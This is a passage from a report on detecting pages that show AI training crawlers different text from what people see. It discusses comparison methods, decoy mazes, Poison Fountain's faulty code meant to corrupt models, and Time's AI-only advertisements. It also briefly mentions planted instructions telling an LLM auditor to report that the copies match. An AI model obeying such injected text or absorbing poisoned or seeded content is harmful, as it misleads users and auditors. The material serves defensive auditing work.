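Both positions that changed had totals of +1 or −1, so the smallest possible change was enough to reverse the sign. Sood and Loguinov (2011), in *Probabilistic Near-Duplicate Detection Using Simhash*, call such bits volatile and show that the bits with totals closest to zero are the most likely to flip when a page changes slightly. A real page has thousands of pieces, so most totals are far from zero and a small edit flips few bits.

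Changing a single character in a copy completely changes an ordinary checksum, so a checksum can show only whether two copies are identical. Simhash also gives a rough idea of how much they differ.

### The other measures

The system compared screenshots of the same size by converting them to greyscale and counting the pixels that differed. It did this when the page opened and again after the click. Comparing screenshots catches small changes to the HTML that alter most of what a person sees, such as a frame that loads another site over the page.

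To compare embedded elements, the system listed the addresses of the images in each copy and calculated what share of all the different images appeared in only one copy. If each copy has ten images and nine are the same, there are 11 different images and two of them appear in only one copy, so the score is 2/11, or about 0.18. The system compared the page's structure in the same way, using the tags that divide a page into blocks and frames.

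Another score compared the network requests that each visit triggered, including redirects and errors. Two visits that ended on different sites would trigger very different requests. The system also compared the total data that each visit downloaded.

Two more measures compared the copies' topics instead of their exact content. One used a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and assigned up to ten topics to each copy's text. The other used an image-recognition network to assign up to ten topics to each screenshot. Comparing topics helps distinguish a news page that has replaced all its headlines from a page that has changed from gardening to slimming pills.

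Finally, across all 33 visits, the system recorded whether a script or similar trick had sent a visitor to another domain, whether the basic Googlebot had received an error while other visitors got a page, and how many different domains the visits had ended on.

### Correcting for a page's own changes

These scores are hard to interpret unless we know how much the page changes by itself. Wu and Davison had dealt with this by fetching pages twice under each identity. Invernizzi and colleagues fetched pages three times per visitor and turned the same idea into a ratio. They compared every pair of a visitor's three copies and averaged the scores, then divided the difference between two visitors' copies by that average.

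The table applies this to three imaginary pages, using the Hamming distance between 64-bit simhashes.

| Page | Distances between the crawler's own three copies | Average | Distance from the visitor's copy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A museum's opening hours | 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| A news site's front page | 9, 10 and 11 | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| A front page with an article only the crawler gets | 9, 10 and 11 | 10 | 30 | 3 |

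The visitor's copies of the first two pages are both at a distance of 12 from the crawler's. The news page varies almost that much between two visits by the same crawler, so the distance is unremarkable there. The museum's page hardly varies between visits, so the same distance needs an explanation, though it may be an innocent one, such as a separate layout for phones.

The researchers gave the classifier these ratios and the pages' own variation. A page whose three copies are identical has an average difference of zero, which can't be a divisor, so an auditor using the method has to treat such pages separately. They are the easiest to check because any difference is unusual.

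The correction makes cloaking harder to spot on a page that changes a lot. Some of the cloaked shops in the study randomly returned an error instead of a page. Copies fetched under the same identity then differed as much as copies fetched under different identities, so the system missed these shops.

### Training and accuracy

The system learned which combinations of scores indicate cloaking from examples of pages that cloaked and pages that did not. For pages that did not, the researchers used 75,079 addresses picked at random from the million most popular sites, as ranked by the traffic-measurement company Alexa, and assumed that none of them cloaked. As examples of cloaking they used 19,867 addresses of shops selling counterfeit luxury goods, which other researchers had collected between February and May 2015 for a study of scams.

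The classifier combined the results of many decision trees into one classification. Each tree was a series of yes-or-no tests on the scores. The researchers trained the classifier on nine tenths of the addresses and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every address had been tested once.

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| All pages classified correctly | 95.5% |
| Honest pages wrongly flagged | 0.9% |
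| Cloaked pages found | 82.0% |
| Cloaked pages missed | 18.0% |

The 95.5 per cent accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because 79 per cent of the test pages were uncloaked and a program that never flagged anything would have scored 79 per cent. The other figures are more informative, and work out to about 680 uncloaked pages wrongly flagged and about 3,600 cloaked pages missed. The researchers could have caught more cloaked pages by accepting more false alarms. They found no obvious best balance and chose the 0.9 per cent false alarm rate.

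In a sample of the supposedly honest pages that the system had flagged, some had changed between fetches, which the system hadn't scheduled close together. Others had failed to load properly or had shown a Cloudflare notice that it was checking the browser. A few popular sites really were cloaking, probably without their owners knowing, because their advertisements changed when a crawler visited. Among the missed pages, some belonged to shops that had closed and returned the same error to everyone, and many others turned out not to cloak at all. Both error rates are therefore probably somewhat too high.

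The training data is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to reuse the system, which learned from shops that swap one whole page for another. Nobody has a comparable collection of pages that plant text for AI crawlers. When Invernizzi and colleagues had a program group the pages by their scores alone, without labelled examples, accuracy fell to 84.6 per cent, false alarms rose to 9.7 per cent, and the program missed 38.9 per cent of the cloaked pages.

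### Cloaking in search results and advertisements

The researchers then ran the trained system on 135,577 unlabelled addresses. It flagged 11.7 per cent of the 115,071 search results and 4.9 per cent of the 20,506 advertisements.

These shares come from places where the researchers expected to find cloaking. The search results were Google's top 100 for luxury brands such as Gucci and Prada, and the advertisements, which targeted mobile users, were for weight-loss products and popular apps. The researchers chose such terms to avoid wasting fetches on harmless pages. Google had presumably removed the most obvious cases, so the sample also favours cloakers who were good at avoiding detection. A random sample of the web would almost certainly contain far less cloaking, and this sample doesn't show how sites treat AI crawlers.

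As with Cloaker Catcher, false alarms make up a larger share of flagged results where cloaking is rarer. At the test's false-alarm rate of 0.9 per cent, about a sixth of the flagged advertisements would not be cloaked.

In the study, 33.6 per cent of the cloaked search results used an ordinary server redirect and another 29.9 per cent redirected visitors with a script. Only 22.0 per cent changed the page without redirecting, compared with 60.6 per cent of the cloaked advertisements. Someone planting text for a training crawler would probably use this last method, which shows everyone a page at the same address.

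### Which measures and visitors mattered

The most useful clue was a script that redirected the visitor to another domain. It appeared on 41.8 per cent of the addresses labelled as cloaked and 0.62 per cent of the others. A seeder would have no reason to use such a script, so most seeded pages would lack this clue.

To find out what each measure contributed, the researchers trained the system on each kind of measure alone, then on all but one kind. Page structure worked best alone, missing the fewest cloaked pages, and topics, embedded elements and screenshots did worst. But removing screenshots from the full system made it miss the most pages, and removing page structure did the least harm. This is probably because screenshots catch pages that the other measures miss, while the other measures together catch most of what page structure finds.

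The researchers also removed visitors one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal hurt detection least. The system still performed acceptably without the mobile user on a phone network and without any comparison of text. Removing more doubled the share of missed pages. False alarms stayed fairly low until only three kinds of visitor were left: a desktop browser, a mobile browser and Googlebot, connecting from cloud and Google addresses. Invernizzi and colleagues call this the minimum for a working system, provided the visitors can click, take screenshots and return several times. They advise repeating the test regularly as cloaking changes.

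That helps keep costs down, since home and phone connections are harder to get than cloud servers. But the finding that the system works without text comparison applies to counterfeit shops, whose structure, images and redirects all differ from the page that Google saw. A training crawl often keeps only the text.

In their conference slides, the researchers estimate that checks of the IP address, the referring page and the user agent alone explain only about one in five cloaked search results. They conclude that hard cases also require comparing the copies' meaning.

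### What still works on extracted text

How much of this design an auditor can use depends on what the crawler's operator saved.

| Measure | If only extracted text is left | If the HTML file is left |
|---|---|---|
| Simhash of visible text | Yes | Yes |
| Topics of the text | Yes | Yes |
| Simhash of the HTML | No | Yes |
| Page structure and image addresses | No | Yes |
| Network requests | No | Only the request for the page itself |
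| Screenshots and their topics | No | Only by opening the file again, perhaps without its original images |

When comparing extracted text, the auditor also has to run both copies through the same extraction software with the same settings. Otherwise, extraction may keep a menu or caption in one copy and drop it from the other, and the comparison will show a difference that was not in the pages the site served.

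The correction for a page's own changes is also harder to apply. The operator usually has one stored copy, perhaps months old, and cannot tell how much the page varied on the day of the crawl. The auditor can estimate this by fetching the page several times now, but an article rewritten since the crawl will still look different from the stored copy.

Comparing only the size of the copies avoids some of this work. Liu and colleagues fetched popular sites under an ordinary user agent and then under two of Anthropic's crawler names, looking for changes in the status code or the length of the response. When the length differed, they checked by hand whether the site had sent a block page. This method works for finding block pages, which are usually much shorter than the pages they replace, but it would miss an altered article of about the same length.

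Simhash can wrongly match long documents that differ, because it ignores the order of the pieces and long documents in one language share many of them. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus (2023)*, which describes a 1.6-terabyte multilingual training set, reports such false matches in a search for near-duplicate web documents. The corpus developers stopped relying on simhash for documents of more than 6,000 characters and looked for long identical passages instead. An auditor comparing two long articles could likewise get a small distance even though the articles differ.

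### One altered sentence

A seeder's most useful change might be a small one, such as adding a false claim to an accurate article. Whole-page scores are bad at finding such changes, and some ignore small differences on purpose. In *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling*, Manku, Jain and Das Sarma (2007) showed how a search engine could use simhash to avoid storing almost the same page twice. They tested it on 8 billion pages and concluded that it was reasonable to treat pages as duplicates if their 64-bit simhashes differed in at most three bits. The method was meant to overlook changes in advertisements, counters and timestamps, which were irrelevant for search.

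The angle between two texts, a standard measure of their similarity, gives an estimate of how many simhash bits a small edit will change. The angle is calculated from a list of each text's pieces and how often they occur. Its cosine is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no pieces in common. In a version of simhash that uses random numbers from a bell curve instead of +1 and −1, the probability that any one bit differs is the angle divided by 180 degrees. Sood and Loguinov expect the ordinary version to behave similarly.

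An article of 1,000 words has about 5,000 letters and nearly as many pieces. Changing "effective" to "ineffective" removes three pieces and adds five. The cosine is then about 0.9992, the angle is 2.3 degrees, and on average less than one bit in 64 flips. Replacing a 20-word sentence changes about 2 per cent of the pieces, which gives a cosine of 0.98, an angle of 11.5 degrees and about four flipped bits. The real number of flipped bits is probably lower, since common pieces such as "tion" would occur in both the old sentence and the new one.

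On the imaginary museum page, whose copies differ from each other by two bits on average, a distance of four bits gives a ratio of 2 and might be worth checking. On the news page, the same distance gives a ratio of 0.4 and would go unnoticed. Changing "effective" to "ineffective" would probably go undetected on both pages, even though it reverses the article's claim.

### Comparing what the copies mean

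To find a change like that, a program has to determine which words or claims differ and whether the difference matters. *Towards Unsupervised Recognition of Token-level Semantic Differences in Related Documents* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2023) defines the task of marking the words that make two documents differ in meaning. It compares the task to "diff", the tool programmers use to list the lines that changed between two versions of a file. Unlike an ordinary diff, which would mark every reworded sentence, a "semantic diff" should mark only the words that change what the text says.

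Their best method uses a language model that turns each word into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning in context. For every word in one document, it finds the word in the other whose numbers are most similar, measured by the cosine again:

difference score of a word = 1 − its highest cosine similarity to any word in the other document

A word scores near 0 if it has a close counterpart and higher if it doesn't. The method needs no labelled examples, but Vamvas and Sennrich say it leaves a lot of room for improvement.

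Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025), in *SwissGov-RSD*, tested how well systems find differences in meaning between versions of real pages. They collected 224 documents that the Swiss government publishes in English, German, French and Italian, whose versions differed because of translation errors or missed updates. Human annotators marked the words that differed in meaning and scored each difference from 1 to 5. The researchers measured how closely each system's scores followed the annotators', on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none. They compared the results with those on an older test, which Vamvas and Sennrich made for their 2023 paper by joining and rearranging short sentences.

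| Method | Older, artificial test | Swiss government pages |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words by meaning, with one of the better models | 45 | 10 to 23 |
| GPT-4o, given three examples | 41 to 43 | 1 to 6 |
| GPT-4o mini, after extra training on the task | 78 to 82 | 1 to 5 |
| A second human annotator | Not reported | 44 to 65 |

The ranges cover the three language pairs. The chatbot models, including the one that had done best on the artificial test, almost completely failed on real pages. They tended to miss differences, especially towards the end of a document, and sometimes returned the wrong number of scores. Even the human annotators agreed only moderately about which words differed.

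Auditors would have an easier job in one respect, because both copies of a page are usually in the same language. The models are also old, with GPT-4o dating from 2024, and stronger ones might do much better, particularly if they only had to list the changed claims instead of scoring every word. Still, the results are a good reason not to trust a chatbot's answer that two long pages have the same content.

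A simpler approach is to compare the pages sentence by sentence. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, used this to measure how much of a page a simple fetcher misses compared with a browser that runs scripts. For each page, he calculated the shares of the browser copy's sentences and numerical facts that also appeared in the simple copy, then averaged the two. Across 3,307 pages where both fetches returned real content, the median was 0.985. But 17.3 per cent of pages lost more than a tenth of their sentences and facts, although both fetchers had the same user agent.

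Those figures show how large a harmless difference can be. A 50-sentence article with one altered sentence would score 0.98 on sentences, very close to the median for ordinary pages, so even this score can't identify the altered article. The list of unmatched sentences is more useful. To check for cloaking, the auditor would reverse Zhang's comparison and list the sentences in the crawler's copy that don't appear in the visitor's copy. A person or a language model could then read a few sentences instead of two whole pages, which might also avoid the trouble that models had with long documents. Including numbers in the comparison helps to catch an altered date or price.

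Zhang also used a language model to judge meaning, one claim at a time. He took 6,156 pairs of a claim and its cited web page from a dataset whose claims experts had checked. The model compared each claim with the passage recorded in 2023 and with the best-matching part of the page in October 2026. An auditor who finds a suspicious claim in the crawler's copy could similarly check whether the visitor's copy supports it.

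The main finding was that most of the apparent changes in meaning came from pages the fetcher had not actually received. Among pages that seemed to have loaded normally, 21.9 per cent no longer appeared to support a claim they had supported in 2023. After Zhang removed block pages, errors, empty page frames and other unusable responses, the figure fell to 5.8 per cent. The lower figure isn't exact, because a language model labelled the responses as usable or not, and a check suggested that it rejected too many.

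Zhang found that simple checks could remove most unusable responses before any comparison of meaning. He flagged a response if it had fewer than 930 characters of text, if a link to an inner page led to the site's front page, or if the response closely resembled what the site returned for a made-up address. Together these checks caught 86 per cent of the unusable responses in a reviewed sample and wrongly flagged about 6 per cent of the good ones.

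None of these studies tested comparison by meaning on cloaked pages, so its error rate there is unknown. An auditor who uses a language model for this comparison also has to guard against instructions in the crawler's copy. Zychlinski's test site showed AI agents instructions that people never saw, and a planted page could include an instruction to report that the two copies match.

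## Sorting the differences: what sites already serve to AI crawlers

A comparison crawl can produce a long list of pages whose copies differ, but very few of them are likely to be seeding. Sites already treat AI crawlers differently to save bandwidth, protect their work, waste a scraper's time or sell advertising. An auditor who recognizes these practices can set most of the list aside.

### The same article in another format

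Some sites offer AI systems their pages in Markdown, a plain text format that uses symbols to mark headings, lists and links. In February 2026 Cloudflare introduced Markdown for Agents, which converts a site's HTML pages to Markdown for programs that request it. The server sends Markdown to any visitor who asks for it, so an auditor can make the same request and read the same text.

Markdown is attractive because it is smaller than HTML. Cloudflare's announcement of the feature took 16,180 tokens as HTML and 3,150 as Markdown, according to company figures cited in King (2026), *The Case for Cloaking for Large Language Models*. Jon Roberts of the magazine publisher People Inc. estimated that 90 per cent of an HTML page is junk to an AI agent, according to Digiday's *People Inc. is building custom APIs to make its journalism easier*. His company is moving to a system that sends AI partners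 the article in Markdown with its author and dates.

Leon Furze's *Letting the Robots In* (2026) reports that Google's John Mueller and Bing's Fabrice Canel argued against duplicate Markdown pages, since language models have trained on plenty of HTML and can read it. Duplicate pages would also give search engines more to crawl.

The practice is still uncommon on large sites. Zhang found 107 sites among the 10,000 most popular that returned Markdown when a program asked for it, not counting a few he had used in a pilot study. Mobian, an advertising technology company, estimates that about 15 per cent of brands have their own Markdown pages, according to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*. But Mobian sells services built on such pages, and it is unclear which brands it counted.

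When a site serves Markdown to AI crawlers, the file looks completely different from the normal web page, but the extracted text is nearly identical, apart from missing menus and perhaps an added date or author. This does no harm to a training corpus and may even give cleaner text. The exception is when a site stores its Markdown copies separately and its owners forget to update them. The crawler may then get last year's price, which could be mistaken for a deliberately altered fact.

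### Text that the crawler doesn't get

Many publishers now refuse AI crawlers that have no agreement with them. Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* reports that both publishers block all AI bots by default and admit only those on a list. Josh London of Reuters explained that the company gave more value than it received. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* reports that Cloudflare's new preset for sites that carry advertising admits search crawlers but refuses AI training on any page with an ad. Under Cloudflare's "pay per crawl" service, a crawler that hasn't paid receives a refusal that states the price.

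These cases are easy to recognise because the crawler gets an error, a price or a short licensing notice where a visitor gets a full article. The corpus loses the article, but the notices contain no false claims, and deduplication should remove most of them because a site tends to send the same one across its pages.

A partly withheld page is harder to spot. King, a search marketer at the agency iPullRank, advises site owners to keep their most valuable material, such as original survey data, out of the copies that AI crawlers receive, because competitors can ask a chatbot to rewrite it as their own. The method relies on AI crawlers not running scripts. King cites an analysis by Vercel and MERJ of more than 500 million GPTBot fetches, which found no sign that GPTBot ran scripts. GPTBot and ClaudeBot downloaded some script files but did not run them.

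Some pages show visitors passages that are missing from the crawler's copy. An auditor can't easily tell whether the site withheld them on purpose, since any site that loads text with a script produces the same difference. Usually the omission only makes the document less informative, but it can also mislead, for example if the crawler receives a company's claims about a drug without the paragraph on side effects.

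### Failures that look like pages

A response with status code 200, which signals success, can still lack the page's main content, although crawlers often treat the code as proof that they have the page. In October 2026, Zhang fetched 7,293 pages with a simple program that ran no scripts, and 60.2 per cent came back with code 200. By his automatic labels, 20.9 per cent of those responses lacked the main content.

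The true figure may be slightly lower. Zhang had a second language model review 300 responses from part of the data, which lowered the estimate for pages in that part from 25.5 to 20.0 per cent, with a margin of error from about 13 to 28 per cent. Zhang then labelled 60 of the reviewed pages himself without seeing the models' answers. He could decide on 57 and agreed with the second model on 47 of them.

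The table shows the automatic labels for all 4,560 responses with code 200. Of these responses, 172 were to addresses that Zhang made up to see how sites handle pages that don't exist, which increases the number of error pages.

| What the simple program received | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The main content of the page | 3,575 | 78.4% |
| An empty frame, often with only menus | 354 | 7.8% |
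| An error message or a different page | 341 | 7.5% |
| A check that the visitor is human | 159 | 3.5% |
| A message refusing access | 83 | 1.8% |
| A placeholder for an unused domain | 27 | 0.6% |
| Only a request to accept cookies | 21 | 0.5% |

The problem was most common among the 10,000 most popular sites, where 26.3 per cent of the successful responses were unusable. Among pages that an existing dataset cited as sources, refusals and human checks made up 8.2 per cent of the successful responses, and two thirds of these refusals and checks came from just four sites, Scribd, MDPI, BioMed Central and Springer. A cluster of odd copies from one publisher therefore probably results from its bot protection.

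The visitor's copy can also be faulty. Zhang's automated browser got no usable content for 6.5 per cent of the pages that the simple program had received properly, sometimes because the site had blocked it and sometimes because the page had failed to load. If an auditor assumes that the browser's copy is what people see, such a page will appear to show an article only to the crawler, just as a seeded page would.

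Testing only home pages underestimates how often sites refuse crawlers. In *Beyond the Landing Page*, Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026) sent several automated browsers to 2,000 popular sites and found that open refusals became more frequent after the first page when they used standard automation software. They counted only error codes, so they would have missed refusals sent with code 200, like those Zhang found.

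Such responses add no false claims to a corpus, but they waste space and can cause a site's home page to be stored under the address of a missing article. They can be detected by looking for repetition, because a site sends much the same text for many addresses. Zhang measured how sites responded to his own program, and a site might treat GPTBot or ClaudeBot better or worse.

### Decoy mazes

Some site owners want a crawler to keep going and find nothing of value. Cloudflare launched AI Labyrinth for them in March 2025. When Cloudflare detects a crawler it considers unauthorised, it adds links, hidden from people, to a series of AI-generated pages. Cloudflare argued that blocking a bot prompts its operator to try another disguise, while a bot that follows the links wastes time and computing power. A visitor that follows several of them is almost certainly a bot, which also helps Cloudflare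 identify new ones.

Cloudflare said it did not want to spread misinformation, so the pages contain real scientific facts unrelated to the site. It also marked them so that search engines would not index them. If that description is accurate, a model trained on the pages would learn nothing false from them. The pages would still add machine-written text to a corpus and make a shop or a local newspaper appear to have published articles about science.

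Independent programmers have released cruder tools. Nepenthes, which appeared in January 2025, slowly serves endless pages, each linking to more, and can fill them with babble that imitates the word patterns of real text. It inspired Iocaine, which also feeds crawlers a maze of generated nonsense. Neither tool's developer promises accurate text, and the babble is meant to be useless as training data.

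A maze looks different from an altered article in a comparison crawl. One site has contributed thousands of pages at addresses that no menu or ordinary article links to. An auditor who fetches one of these addresses as a visitor may get the same nonsense, an error or the site's normal front page. The harm depends on how much of the text survives filtering, and Zhang and colleagues showed that filters can miss tarpit text. It is unclear how many sites run mazes.

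### Text meant to damage models

Poison Fountain goes further than the mazes. The Register reported in January 2026 that its organisers wanted to damage AI systems because they considered machine intelligence a threat to humanity. They asked site owners to pass its material on to AI crawlers. This included computer code with subtle errors, which could teach a model to make similar errors if enough of it reached the training data. The Register's source claimed that five people were involved, some of them employees of large American AI companies, but The Register could not confirm this.

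There is no public evidence that Poison Fountain has changed any model. The finding that 250 documents were enough for a backdoor is a poor guide here, because varied mistakes in code have to compete with a great deal of correct code. A developer should still remove its faulty code, since filters have difficulty recognising a faulty program that looks normal. Comparing the crawler's copy with the page visitors see at the same address would reveal code or technical text only in the crawler's copy, often on a site about something else.

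Google may also be sending false data to bots. AdExchanger's *Google Is Feeding Bad Data To Rival Scrapers* relays a report that Google does this in its search results when it is confident that the visitor is an automated scraper. The apparent targets are companies that copy search results and sell them, especially SerpApi, which Google has sued. AdExchanger's *Scamming The AI Search Scrapers; Skydancing In The Dark* gives an example from firms that track search rankings, where a search for a baby stroller in Brazil returned dental supplies. The firms believe this was deliberate, though an honest mistake is conceivable because the Portuguese word "carrinhos" can mean both strollers and carts.

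These reports are second-hand and concern search results, a small part of a typical training crawl, but they suggest a risk for auditors. If a site sends false text to any bot it detects, an auditor's disguised crawl may receive the false copy while the declared crawler receives the real one.

### Are decoys justified?

Publishers who favour strong countermeasures say that crawlers keep returning after being blocked. In Digiday's *The transatlantic push to rein in stealth bots is gathering pace*, Roberts says that People Inc. admits 38 bots a day and blocks tens of millions of requests. The blocked crawlers return first without a name, then posing as people, then as Google's crawler, and finally through home internet connections. The Financial Times described one account that tried to open about a million articles in eight hours from roughly 700,000 IP addresses. These are the publishers'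 own figures, and they don't show how many of the scrapers work for AI companies.

More than 300 publishing executives also lobbied the US Congress in September 2026 for the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which would force crawlers to identify themselves and their purpose. A coalition of British and American publishers asked the UK government for a similar law in October.

Critics worry about the effect on other people who use automated tools. Tori Noble, in a June 2026 article on Techdirt's *open web* page, writes that journalists, security researchers, price comparison services and the Internet Archive all depend on crawling. She grants that AI bots can overload a site and that publishers' economic fears are understandable. Her article is about blocking bots, but decoys can also mislead researchers, who would notice an error but may not notice a convincing false page. Even the developer of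 Nepenthes warned users that the tool could not distinguish search crawlers from AI crawlers and that their sites would probably vanish from search results.

The argument for decoys is strongest against a crawler that keeps returning in disguise after the owner has tried to refuse it. It is weaker against declared crawlers such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot, which obeyed robots.txt when Liu and colleagues tested them. True but irrelevant text, as in Cloudflare's maze, wastes a scraper's resources without the risk that someone later learns a falsehood from a model. Babble and faulty code carry that risk, and may harm users who have never scraped anything.

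### Advertisements that only AI systems see

The clearest documented case of extra text for AI crawlers comes from Time magazine. Working with Mobian, Time began producing Markdown versions of its pages in June 2026. On 28 July it started placing advertisements in them for about 70 AI agents that it allows access (The Media Copilot, *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots*, 2026). The first buyers were Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute, a professional body.

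Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, requested the same articles under different user-agent names. The server returned the usual HTML page for Chrome's name and chose a version for the other requests based on the name used.

| Name the visitor gave | What time.com sent |
|---|---|
| GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Markdown, with an advertisement on about a quarter of pages |
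| ClaudeBot and Claude-User (Anthropic) | The same |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | The same |
| Googlebot and Bingbot | The page that people see |
| The crawlers of Common Crawl and Meta | An error with no text |

The advertisement appeared between the headline and the article, and made up 41 to 70 per cent of each file that had one. Ally's advertisement contained tables of facts about the bank, claims about its services and seven questions with answers, including "What bank is best for everyday spending and saving?" The answers named Ally first and were vague about its competitors. A label at the top identified the block as sponsored content and named the client.

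Lane's first results were wrong because he used one download program for all his requests, and the server refused it whenever he gave its name as GPTBot, ChatGPT-User or Claude-User. When he sent the same names from different software, he got the Markdown and the advertisements. He concluded that the server had detected a mismatch between the given name and the program's encryption fingerprint. The German programmer Vincent Schmalbach also tested the site and found that it refused GPTBot and ChatGPT-User, according to CNews' *В интернете появилась спецреклама для ИИ-ботов. Живые люди ее не видят* (2026). Schmalbach may have had the same problem, or Time may have changed its settings.

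MarTech's *Time's AI-only ads may be marketing's next frontier* reports that The Register reproduced Schmalbach's findings with tools that simulate crawlers. None of the testers had an AI company's IP addresses, so the tests don't prove what the real GPTBot receives, but they show that claiming a crawler's name was enough to get the advertisements.

The reports also disagree about where the advertisements appear. According to CNews, The Register found them only in special projects, such as Time's list of the best inventions of 2025, and not in news articles. But when Lane describes how little of a page the journalism occupies, he mentions a report on wildfires and an interview with a head of state.

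Mark Howard, Time's chief operating officer, told Marketing Brew (*Some companies are using ads to influence AI agents*) that the advertisements' aim was to get brand facts into the AI's "knowledge layer". Mobian's chief executive, Jonah Goodhart, told Digiday that influencing ChatGPT could be worth more than any single campaign. The product is mainly for AI search, and Mobian measures its success by asking AI search engines the advertisement's questions. But if GPTBot and ClaudeBot receive the same files as Lane did, the advertisements may also enter training data, which would make this an openly labelled form of seeding.

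The label offers limited protection because it can be separated from the text it covers. Lane points out that AI search systems split long pages into pieces, and a piece from the middle of the block would contain Ally's claims under Time's address with no sign that Ally had paid for them. A training pipeline could cause the same problem by dropping the label during extraction or splitting a long document.

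In a comparison, these pages look like Markdown for Agents with a large block of new sentences, many about a company that the article doesn't mention. An auditor who has already dismissed Markdown as harmless could easily miss the block. The written policy doesn't reveal the advertisements either. When Lane checked Time's llms.txt, a file in which a site describes its content and preferences for AI systems, it allowed only OpenAI, Perplexity, Scale and ElevenLabs, yet the server sent advertisements to visitors using Anthropic's names.

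### How marketers, Perplexity and Google see AI-only pages

Search marketers disagree about whether showing AI systems a different page is legitimate. King defends it, arguing that Google forbids cloaking but ChatGPT has no such guidelines. He notes that adding text for AI crawlers would work, but he recommends removing text instead. He also tells readers not to try it on Google, or on pages they want AI products to cite.

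In *Why We Should Fear The Shadow Web We're Building For AI*, Green (2026) worries that marketers are forgetting what search engines taught them. He expects AI companies to start distrusting pages made only for their systems. He distinguishes these pages from Markdown for Agents, which only converts what people can already see. A former member of Google's webspam team, writing in Search Engine Journal, takes a middle position. He advises marketers to read Google's definition of cloaking, which depends on intent, and notes that nobody polices AI answers the way Google polices search.

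Before Green's article appeared, and less than two weeks after Time's advertisements became public, Perplexity said that it had stopped them from influencing its search index, according to Digiday's *Perplexity blocks Time’s ads served to AI agents, calling them ‘deceptive’*. It also warned that publishers who use them risk a lower trust score. Perplexity did not define "deceptive" or explain how it was blocking the advertisements. Goodhart replied that models give worse answers when they have wrong facts about brands, and that a model could weigh the advertiser's information and ignore it. The point about accuracy is fair, but a model can discount an advertisement only if it can identify it as one.

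Google's spam policies cover only its own products. Google clarified them in May 2026 and now counts "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as spam. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that Google may act against sites that do this. Time and King both serve Google's crawler the same page that people see, so the policy doesn't seem to apply to them.

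### A working test

Google's definition of cloaking depends on what the site owner intended, which an auditor usually can't find out. The effect is easier to judge. The auditor can compare the two versions of a page and ask whether a reader who saw both would find the crawler's version misleading about the facts.

A Markdown copy with the same facts passes the test. So does a copy with a different price, if each price is correct for the country the request came from. Faulty code from Poison Fountain fails, and so does the hostile profile that SPLX showed to AI products. A block page passes because it makes no claims, but it should still be discarded. The science pages in Cloudflare's maze also pass but should be discarded, because they don't show what the site publishes. The test only detects deception, so a developer still needs the usual quality filters.

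The auditor should run the test on the text that would go into the training set. The complete file of Time's advertisement would probably pass, because a reader would see the sponsorship label and discount the claims. Without the label, the same sentences read as Time's own advice on choosing a bank, and the text fails.

Two kinds of difference remain difficult. The first is a single sentence that differs so that the two versions contradict each other. The auditor has to find out which is true, and the page people see may be the outdated one. The second is a set of additions that are all true but all favour one company, which a seeder could use to promote it. Fact-checking would find no errors, but a model trained on many such pages might still learn the preference, so the auditor also has to ask who benefits from the added text and whether the same additions appear on other sites.

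## Checking a training crawl and acting on the result

A comparison can reveal cloaking only if the auditor has both versions of the page. Investigators of search cloaking could usually get both without the search engine's help, but with a training crawl, the crawler's operator may be the only one who can.

### Why an outsider can catch a scammer but not a careful seeder

Dagger could catch search scams even on sites that checked whether a visitor's IP address belonged to Google, because a scammer has to show customers the scam and usually shows a suspected crawler something else.

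A seeder can show every human visitor an ordinary page. If the site also checks IP addresses, an outsider who claims to be GPTBot gets that page too, and only OpenAI's stored copy is different.

| Site | Real crawler gets | Outsider using the crawler's name gets | Ordinary visitor gets | Can an outsider find a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search scam that checks addresses | Keyword page | Keyword page or harmless page | Scam | Yes |
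| Seeded page that checks only the user agent | Planted text | Planted text | Ordinary page | Yes |
| Seeded page that checks addresses | Planted text | Ordinary page | Ordinary page | No |

This is a deduction from how servers recognise visitors, and it doesn't always hold because some sites identify visitors carelessly. For example, Time's server sent its AI advertisements to testers whose IP addresses didn't belong to any AI company.

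An AI product's answers may also reveal planted text. Seiden and colleagues showed that a chatbot's answer can reveal which visitor's copy of a page it came from, so an outsider could ask a chatbot about a suspect page and look for claims that are missing from the version people see. But their method covers pages fetched for answers, and a careful seeder would send ChatGPT-User the ordinary page. The test might still work where a company reuses one crawl for search and training, as OpenAI says it may, because text served to GPTBot could then appear in search answers. Nobody seems to have tried this.

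A service such as Cloudflare, which passes a site's pages to its visitors, could compare what GPTBot receives with what browsers receive. A hosting company, or the owner of a hacked site, could inspect the server itself. These parties can see more than an ordinary outsider, but they would need a reason to look.

Common Crawl publishes its stored copies, so anyone can look up what CCBot received at an address and compare it with a fresh copy. A seeder who targets CCBot to reach many developers at once therefore leaves public evidence. Zhang and colleagues found tarpit pages in the stored copies without help from any AI company.

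Common Crawl's files can't show what a site served to GPTBot, however. Graf and colleagues used them as a reasonable proxy for the pages that training crawlers can reach, which suited their question about comment sections. But a site can treat each crawler differently, as Time's did, so a clean copy in Common Crawl shows only that the site didn't cloak for CCBot on that visit.

The operator of a training crawler has some advantages over a search engine in detecting cloaking. A search engine's disguised visitor has to pass for a customer, while a training crawler's disguised visitor usually only has to avoid being linked to the crawler, since everyone else gets the ordinary page. The disguise should also last longer, because a seeder can't see which pages a developer has dropped from a training set. A spammer could work out a search engine's secret addresses from the logs of sites that vanished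 from its results.

### What to keep from the original crawl

The check starts when the crawler first saves a page. The operator should keep the file as the server sent it, along with the time, the final address after any redirects, the status code and the headers. The record should also include the crawler's user agent and IP address, and whether it ran scripts. An auditor needs the user agent and IP address to know how the crawler appeared to the site, and the time to help tell an updated page from a cloaked one.

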